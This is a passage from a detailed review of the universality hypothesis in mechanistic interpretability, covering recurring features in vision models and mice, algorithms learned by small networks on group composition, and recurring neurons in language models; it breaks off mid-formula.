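# Universality in mechanistic interpretability: whether neurons, features and circuits recur across models

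## The universality hypothesis and the evidence from vision models

The universality hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability is the claim that neural networks trained separately on similar tasks come to contain similar internal parts. Researchers in this field try to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This work is slow, and they usually study one model at a time. If the hypothesis is true, what they learn from one model applies to others; otherwise, they have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

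Researchers first stated the universality hypothesis in its present form for vision models, which are networks that process images, and much of the early evidence comes from these models.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of activations in earlier layers, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a number called its activation. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each neuron repeats this calculation at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Sometimes one neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights connecting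 them, that carries out a computation. For example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, while monosemantic neurons respond to only one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and these contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because each weight can connect many pairs of features. If two neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible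 connections.

Olah and colleagues traced at least some of these neurons to what they call superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. InceptionV1 has the clean car detector described above, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is possible because a layer of n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition matters for universality because two networks could represent exactly the same features without having any neurons in common.

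### Convergent learning

*Zoom In* presents three claims as speculative. The first two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues modeled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even at that risk.

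Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already explored the idea in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network closely based on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers investigated whether they had also learned the same neurons.

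To find out, Li and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and computed the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another. They then paired neurons in two ways. In a semi-matching, each neuron takes its best-correlated counterpart, and several neurons may share one. In a one-to-one matching, every neuron gets a partner of its own, chosen so that the total correlation is as high as possible. The best pairs were nearly perfect. Many other neurons had no good partner at all, and the share with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was far larger in the later convolutional layers:

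| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A neuron with no match in another network does not necessarily represent a feature that the other network lacks. One network might use six neurons to represent the variety of human faces where another uses five, leaving one of the six without a match. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A good prediction took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Grouping neurons by these weights revealed small clusters, such as four neurons in one network that together represented roughly the same thing as four in the other. They concluded that networks often share small subspaces (sets of directions) but divide them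 differently among individual neurons, and that some rare features do not form every time a network is trained. For layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

A stricter test gave the hypothesis less support. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) counted two groups of neurons as matching only if weighted sums of the neurons in each group could reproduce every neuron in the other to within a small error. They compared copies of two later designs, VGG and ResNet, trained from different random seeds. In most convolutional layers very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and output sometimes matched better, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the networks sharing the same input images and output labels. They left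 open whether the networks really differ that much or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. Later work gives some support to the second explanation. According to the review in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), large recent comparisons find that early layers resemble early layers and late layers resemble late ones. This pattern holds even when the method has to pair individual neurons, with scores clearly above chance, though such scores can still fall far short of an exact match.

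### Curves and frequency boundaries

Olah and colleagues studied a few features closely in one network and then looked for them in others, rather than correlating every neuron with every other. Their first example was the curve detector, an early-layer neuron that responds to curved lines at one orientation. Curve detectors come in families that together cover all orientations. Strong evidence suggests that these neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They respond as expected to artificial curves, their incoming weights implement a procedure for detecting curves, and setting weights by hand to follow the same procedure produces neurons that behave very similarly.

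The second example is the high-low frequency detector, which nobody had thought to look for. It responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). This often happens at the edge of an in-focus object against a blurred background.

Both families appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image classifiers with quite different designs. Olah and colleagues also saw them in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They still called this evidence "anecdotal". It covered a couple of simple, early features, and they did not say how many features they had looked for in other models and failed to find.

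They also explained why correlations like those of Li and colleagues could not show whether networks had learned the same features. Suppose one network has a detector for fur texture and another has a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Their activations will be correlated on ordinary photographs, but only the fur detector would respond to a picture of a fur rug. To demonstrate universality, researchers would therefore need to characterise several features and show that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, they would also need to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features.

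In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Ludwig Schubert and others in the group found these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 at nearly the same relative depth as in InceptionV1, between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. When they broke down the detectors' incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they found two components each time, one responding to high-frequency texture in general and one to low-frequency texture, which the detector placed side by side. This is evidence for a shared circuit as well as a shared feature, though only for one family of early neurons.

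Olah and colleagues thought that the kind of science interpretability could become depended on whether universality held. If it held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer between models and others would have to be learned afresh. They thought researchers could still study circuits without universality, much as people could still study anatomy if every species had unrelated organs, but few would then study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals.

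### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

If different artificial networks learn the same features, animal brains might share them. Neuroscientists already believed that the visual cortex contains curve detectors, so finding them in networks did not predict anything new about brains. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature unknown to biologists in artificial networks, and then in an animal, would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

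Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something close to them in mice. The researchers showed thousands of photographs to awake mice while recording from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image, then used it to generate twenty images for each neuron that excited it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. When they showed such images to the same mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image.

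Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and accepted any crop from a particular texture in the other. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part, and in about 5% it preferred lower ones. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

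This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the search did not presuppose a frequency boundary, but the match is not exact. In the artificial detectors, the low-frequency half comes from a component that responds to smooth texture in general, whereas the mouse neurons respond to a specific pattern there. Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test of the neurons' function on the predictive model rather than on the animals. In that test, 99% of the neurons preferred images containing an object boundary. They did not look for the two-component wiring that Schubert's group had found in artificial networks, and they note that other species, including primates, remain to be compared. By the standard that Olah and colleagues set for artificial networks, the detectors in mice and networks strongly resemble each other but have not yet been shown to be the same feature.

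### Comparisons across many models

Rather than studying a few features closely, Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, examined over 200,000 dimensions, the principal components of layers' activations (the directions along which activity varies most). They scored each one by how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it, averaged over the other networks in a set. Whether the networks in a set differed in seed, architecture or training task, most dimensions were specific to one network, and a small subset recurred in all of them. The recurring dimensions also best matched brain scans of people looking at the same images. Untrained networks shared dimensions too, simply because they received the same images, but those dimensions matched the brain scans much less well.

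In the broadest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined which properties recur across 162 vision models. They fed each model 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and recorded the activations in its next-to-last layer. They then extracted 50 dimensions per model, based on how similar its activations were for each pair of photographs. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per photograph, giving how strongly that photograph expresses the dimension. Because every model's lists refer to the same photographs, they can be compared directly, whichever neurons produced them.

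For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and measured the agreement of each matched pair by the squared cosine, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no photographs in common. The universality of dimension k in model m is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

U(m,k) = (1/161) × Σ cos²(w(m,k), w(m′,k′)), summed over the 161 other models m′

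Here w is the list of numbers, and k′ is the partner of k in model m′. A correction brings the agreement expected by chance to about zero.

Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the extraction on the same model agree only to about 0.84, so the top score is 64% of the highest one could expect. Human raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on 1,059 of the dimensions. They could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a concept such as animals or food, sometimes combined with visual similarity. The model-specific dimensions that raters could interpret tended to concern colour or texture. They still contributed as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities as the universal ones did.

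Universality had no reliable relation to a model's size or accuracy, and neither architecture nor a larger version of ImageNet made a significant difference. The training task did matter, since among networks of one design trained on the same images, those that learned to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that learned geometric tasks or simple image processing such as removing noise. Very narrow data may matter too, as a model trained only on faces scored about half as high as models trained on varied objects. The null results deserve some caution because several rest on ten or so models, few enough to miss a moderate effect. Mahner and colleagues add that their models mostly suit tasks people find useful, and that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

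This is compatible with the earlier work, in which simple early features recurred and neurons in later layers mostly failed to match. A dimension drawn from similarities between photographs can recur even if every network spreads it over its neurons differently, which is roughly what Li and colleagues had proposed for small groups of neurons. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), also lists single neurons, called "Rosetta neurons", that recur across architectures, training methods and tasks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) found that, across four vision models, neurons that responded more selectively had closer matches in other models. If that holds generally, polysemantic neurons account for part of the poor matching.

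### What counts as the same

These studies do not all test the same claim, and it helps to separate the levels at which two models can be alike. The division into four comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*:

- Functional: the models give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic: they reach those outputs by the same steps, as two programs might both sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours.
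- Representational: their activations contain the same information, however they arrange it.
- Implementation: individual components, such as single neurons, do the same specialised job in each model.

Networks can be similar at one level and differ at another. Li and colleagues' four networks had nearly equal accuracy, yet most neurons in the fourth layer had no counterpart. Mahner and colleagues measured representational similarity and say little about algorithms. The work on high-low frequency detectors concerns implementation and, through the weights, a small part of the algorithm.

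*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality claim. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same specific features and circuits. Under weak universality, models draw on a common family of solutions, but which of them a given model uses is partly arbitrary. A periodic table of features and circuits would be useful in both cases, but under weak universality a researcher would still have to check which entries a given model contains.

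Any result about universality depends on what the researchers varied, which can be the random seed, the model's size or architecture, the data, or the training method. Changing the seed is usually the smallest of these changes, so differences between seeds are especially hard to reconcile with strong universality, because no difference in design or data can explain them.

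## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out completely

Nobody has a list of the features that a vision model could learn. If a search finds a feature in one model but not in another, the second model may lack it or the search may have missed it. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by using a mathematical task called group composition, for which the possible features are known from theory before training. They trained many small networks on the task, worked out how the networks computed their answers, and checked which of the possible features each one used.

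Other researchers then analyzed the same kinds of network and disagreed about the algorithm. Their dispute matters for universality because determining whether two networks have learned the same thing requires knowing what each has learned.

### Groups and irreducible representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Combining three elements in a row gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The whole numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, which means adding and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 2 + 4 = 1. The permutation group S5 consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two rearrangements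 means carrying out one after the other. Below, ab means a combined with b, and c⁻¹ means the inverse of c.

In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (This is unrelated to the internal representations of a neural network.) An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller representations acting separately. Every finite group has finitely many of these. For addition modulo n, nearly all of them turn each number x into a rotation of the plane by x × k × 360°/n, where the whole number k is the frequency. S5 has six, apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Two more, the "standard" and "standard-sign" representations,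 use 4×4 matrices, another two use 5×5 matrices, and the last uses 6×6 matrices.

### The algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute ab in three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal.

When c is the right answer, ab and c⁻¹ cancel and the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For a rotation by angle θ, the trace is 2cos θ, which has its maximum of 2 when θ is zero.

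Take addition modulo 5 with a = 2 and b = 4. At frequency k, the score of answer c is 2cos(72° × k × (6 − c)), which gives:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The right answer, 1, scores highest at both frequencies. One network could use only frequency 1 and another only frequency 2, and they would give the same answer to every sum without sharing a feature. A network can also use several frequencies and add the scores. Here the total is 4 for the right answer and −1 for each of the others, a larger gap than either frequency gives alone.

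Some irreducible representations are not enough by themselves. For example, the sign representation gives the top score to half the elements of S5, so a network needs at least one other representation to find the answer.

### What Chughtai and colleagues found

Their main network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It learned S5 from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same set-up, explains that the remaining pairs are new combinations of elements the network has already seen, so it can get them right only by learning the rule.

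The network used two irreducible representations, sign and standard. The scores the algorithm predicts for these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's own scores. Of the 128 neurons, 7 were used for the sign representation, 119 for the standard one, and 2 never activated.

Chughtai and colleagues then ran ablations, removing part of a network's activity to see how its output changed. They tracked the loss, a measure of error that would be about 4.8 for random guessing among 120 answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.0000024. Removing the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the matching part for the sign representation raised it to 0.0009. Removing the rest of the hidden activity made no difference, and replacing the neurons with the exact entries of the matrices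 cut the loss by 70%.

To test universality, they trained MLPs and small transformers (the design behind most language models) on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination. They also trained 50 MLPs on S5 that differed only in their seed. They found signs of the same algorithm in all the networks, but the networks differed in which representations they used. The four transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 56 frequencies to choose from, used these:

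| Seed | Frequencies, in the order learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 occurs twice. The MLPs used 10 to 15 frequencies for the same task, although they had fewer parameters than the transformers.

Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality (a shared family of solutions) and against strong universality (the same specific features every time). For addition modulo 113, though, some variation in frequencies was bound to occur. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant only relabels the numbers, and this can turn any frequency into any other. No frequency therefore suits the task better than another.

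S5 is a better test because its irreducible representations are not interchangeable. Which ones a network learned varied with the seed. Across the 50 seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, the two 5×5 representations and standard-sign less often, and the 6×6 one never. Most networks used two representations and some used more. They learned the sign representation early, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Of the four transformers trained on S5, two combined sign with standard and two combined it with standard-sign. These differences are evidence against strong universality, because the networks had the same design and task.

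### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects, and found a different algorithm. It relies on subgroups. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 5 in place. Combining each of its members with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 5 to place 1. In the great majority of neurons, each input's contribution was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup.

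Suppose a network has to determine whether ab, meaning b followed by a, moves object 5 to place 1. It does if b moves object 5 to some place and a moves whatever is there to place 1. One neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The input from b supplies the number assigned to the place where b puts object 5. The input from a supplies the negative of the number assigned to the place whose contents a moves to place 1. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If they differ, the sum is positive or negative. These neurons use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so detecting every mismatch takes further neurons with other number assignments. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, identify the permutation without multiplying any matrices.

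Most of the original evidence fits both algorithms. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets also produces scores that correlate with the traces, and both accounts predict that removing the relevant activity ruins performance. Evidence of the matrix multiplication itself would have settled the question, but Stander and colleagues found it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had explained how neurons multiply signs but had left the larger multiplications mostly unexplained. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation. Chughtai and colleagues had also noticed that the inputs' internal codes clustered into cosets in a two-dimensional plot, but could not say whether this meant anything.

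How much the networks seem to differ depends on which account one accepts. Stander and colleagues found circuits in different runs that used the cosets of the same subgroup but concentrated on different irreducible representations. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of the neurons were right but incomplete. In the standard representation of S5, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the permutations shuffle five objects. Each neuron depends on where the matrices send such vectors, so it uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets.

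The account explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than standard-sign, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two have matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has 5 members for standard and 10 for standard-sign. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so it takes at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. Across the representations of S5, networks more often learn those with smaller sets, though the choice is still partly random.

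Wu and colleagues also tested the rival explanations more strictly. They wrote programs that used an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out too much, the program can guarantee nothing. With their own explanation, the programs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. With the coset explanation, they guaranteed nothing for any network. This suggests that the coset explanation leaves out important details, but does not refute it, since a poor guarantee may come from a clumsy translation into a program.

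Wu and colleagues found neurons with both properties in every network they examined, which supports the universality of the neurons' general form. They claim to understand the whole computation in only about half of the networks. Many of the others did not fit the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Networks with the same design and accuracy may therefore differ in how they combine similar neurons, as well as in the representations they use.

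### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute concerns modular addition. The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues amounts to placing the two numbers on a circle and adding their angles, like working out what time it will be in three hours. Neel Nanda and others had already described this "clock" algorithm in a transformer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm.

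In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, as the clock algorithm does. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. The clock requires multiplying the inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

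The pizza algorithm's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(180° × k × (a − b)/n)|, so it also depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example modulo 5, with a = 2 and b = 4, this factor reduces the scores to 31% of the clock's at frequency 1 and 81% at frequency 2. For 3 + 3, which has the same answer, the two algorithms' scores are the same. Inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks make up for this by using several frequencies.

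In a network whose attention was fixed and uniform, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores at each frequency tested, and the clock formula about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention gradually from fixed to ordinary across networks, they found a sharp switch from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the switch came closer to ordinary attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, but some networks did arrange the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

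This seemed to undermine even weak universality, because a modest design change led to a different algorithm on the same data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's joint inputs as a and b varied. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, the shape was the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They then trained hundreds of new networks, and those with ordinary attention were again almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

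An MLP that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead. The disc is a linear projection of this torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean learning either one shape or a projection of it. This makes the clock and pizza a much weaker counterexample to universality, but strong universality still fails because networks with the same shape at each frequency can learn different frequencies.

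### A more abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for what the clock, pizza and coset algorithms have in common. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, its remainder modulo 91 must be 10. Each of the two remainders narrows the answer down to a coset, and the answer lies where the cosets overlap.

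McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar even when the modulus is prime and has no useful cosets. A neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on a circle reordered to suit that frequency, a set they call an approximate coset. Several frequencies pick out different sets containing the right answer, and the output layer finds their overlap. The researchers proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly is at most proportional to the logarithm of n, and the number that networks learned did grow logarithmically. The theory thus predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will use but not which ones, as weak universality would broadly suggest.

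The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, simple waves in a and b described nearly all the neurons well, and replacing neurons with fitted waves did not lower accuracy across a wide range of training settings. Deeper transformer layers needed more complicated waves. One-layer MLPs that received the numbers without a learned encoding were an exception to the logarithmic rule, as they used every available frequency. Such networks all have the same set of frequencies, so whether strong universality holds for these features can depend on a small design detail. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these networks use every frequency.

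McCracken and colleagues deliberately define their common algorithm loosely. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron fits the definition. Their substantive finding is therefore that networks of many designs learn wave-shaped neurons. A researcher would still have to work out which frequencies each network uses and how the network combines them. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group. For permutations they rely on the coset account, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete, and they did not test the groups in between.

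Theoretical work has begun to explain why networks learn irreducible representations. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each is present in the numerical encoding of the inputs. In the usual encoding for modular addition, a list of zeros with a single 1, every frequency is equally strong, so the order may depend on the random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends earlier theory of modular addition to other groups.

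Marchetti and colleagues also studied sequences of more than two elements, where the best procedure depends on the architecture. The width a two-layer network needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A recurrent network can combine the elements one at a time, in order, and a deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel. These networks can all build on the same representations but carry out the computation in different steps.

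### From toy tasks to language models

The S5 results show that networks with the same design, trained on the same task, can learn different features. We can't infer from them how much language models differ from one another, because that depends on conditions that the toy tasks leave out.

A small network trained on a single task can stop once it has found any adequate solution. In modular addition, a handful of frequencies is enough and the rest add little. A language model learns many tasks at once from data in which some features are far more useful than others, and the most useful ones might appear in every run. A larger model might also have room for several solutions where a small one has room for one. The toy results leave it unclear whether size has this effect, because in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments the transformers had more parameters than the MLPs but learned fewer representations.

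The tasks are also unusually regular. Every element of a group has an inverse, so either input can be recovered from the result and the other input. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) notes that most analyses of this kind have dealt with such operations, leaving open what happens when an operation can't be undone because it merges different inputs. Marchetti and colleagues cite work that found related wave-like features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. This supports the idea that findings about arithmetic transfer to language models, but it is little evidence about features for syntax or facts, where no theory lists the features to expect.

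Without such a list, rival explanations are harder to tell apart. Stander and colleagues could run their networks on every possible input and had a well-developed mathematical theory of the task, but they still found it hard to be confident in their conclusions. Researchers can test a language model on only a sample of its possible inputs, and how similar two circuits look on that sample may not show whether they use variants of the same algorithm.

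The main S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied contained only two of the six possible circuits, and they found most of the others only by examining more networks. They therefore recommended checking explanations of language models across several models, starting with MultiBERTs, a collection of language models trained from different random seeds.

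## Single neurons in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. No theory lists the features it might learn, so researchers have searched for recurring neurons in two ways. Some choose a recognisable feature, such as French text, and look for neurons that track it in each model. This method finds only features that somebody thought to test. Others compare separately trained models to find neurons that respond to the same inputs, then investigate what those neurons do. This can reveal unexpected features, but it misses any that each model spreads over different neurons.

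In both cases the neurons are units of the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately.

### Starting from a known feature

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using k-sparse probes. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the feature. Raising k shows how much other neurons add. If one neuron predicts French text almost as well as 256 neurons do, the model may have a neuron dedicated to French. A feature that can be predicted well only from several neurons may be spread across them.

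"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupations.

In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". Many single neurons distinguished a term from its component words almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other combinations. Each also responded to other phrases, some of them more strongly. Because these other phrases were mostly different for each neuron, the neurons' summed activation separated "social security"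 almost perfectly from everything else. Representing phrases by combinations of neurons works well because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so the model never needs to represent two at once.

This is superposition in a working language model. If two models each spread "social security" over three neurons, but those neurons also responded to different unrelated phrases in each model, a search for matching neurons would miss that both models represent "social security".

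In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed to represent the context of a whole passage. One responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. French neurons appeared in both the 70-million-parameter model and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the researchers tested them by ablation, fixing the activation at zero. In the smaller model, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other text. In the larger model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. A single neuron may matter less in the larger model because it has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one.

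Model size had mixed effects on other features too. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. For some features, including many facts about people, only the larger models had a single neuron that detected the feature well. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size, and for some very simple text features the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and Nanda's group suggest that larger models sometimes split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

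### Why a good probe score is not enough

A probe for one feature can score well on a neuron that also responds to other features if the test contains few examples of them. One neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random counterexamples to lower the score much.

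The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead researchers about what it represents. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one neuron in an early layer responded to a wide range of phrases, including "prime factors". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A larger sample might show something else. To prove that a neuron is monosemantic, researchers would have to define its feature exactly and rule out every rare exception. Even the French neuron responds to French names in non-French text.

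For larger k, a probe score alone is also ambiguous. Suppose that no single neuron identifies living female footballers but three together do. The three neurons might be polysemantic, with the feature in superposition, or they might cleanly represent "living", "female" and "plays football".

### Starting from agreement between models

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) chose which neurons to study by comparing copies of GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI. They used a public replication that includes five copies each of the small and medium versions, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and computed the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the other four of the same size.

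A high correlation alone does not show that two models share a neuron, because the best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by chance. Two layers may also contain similar information but divide it differently among their neurons. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each rotated "neuron" is a random mixture of all the real neurons in its layer, so the layer keeps nearly the same information but loses its original division into neurons. If a neuron matches these mixtures as well as it matches real neurons, the correlation is not evidence of a shared neuron.

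Image classifiers can depend on how their activity is divided among neurons, even if that division differs from one network to another. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated a network's layers and retrained the layers after them. The network did not regain its accuracy, so its division into neurons mattered. But networks with different seeds divided their activity differently, even when they were very wide.

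The excess correlation of neuron i measures how much better it matches real neurons than rotated ones:

excess(i) = (1/4) × Σ [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j)], summed over the four other models

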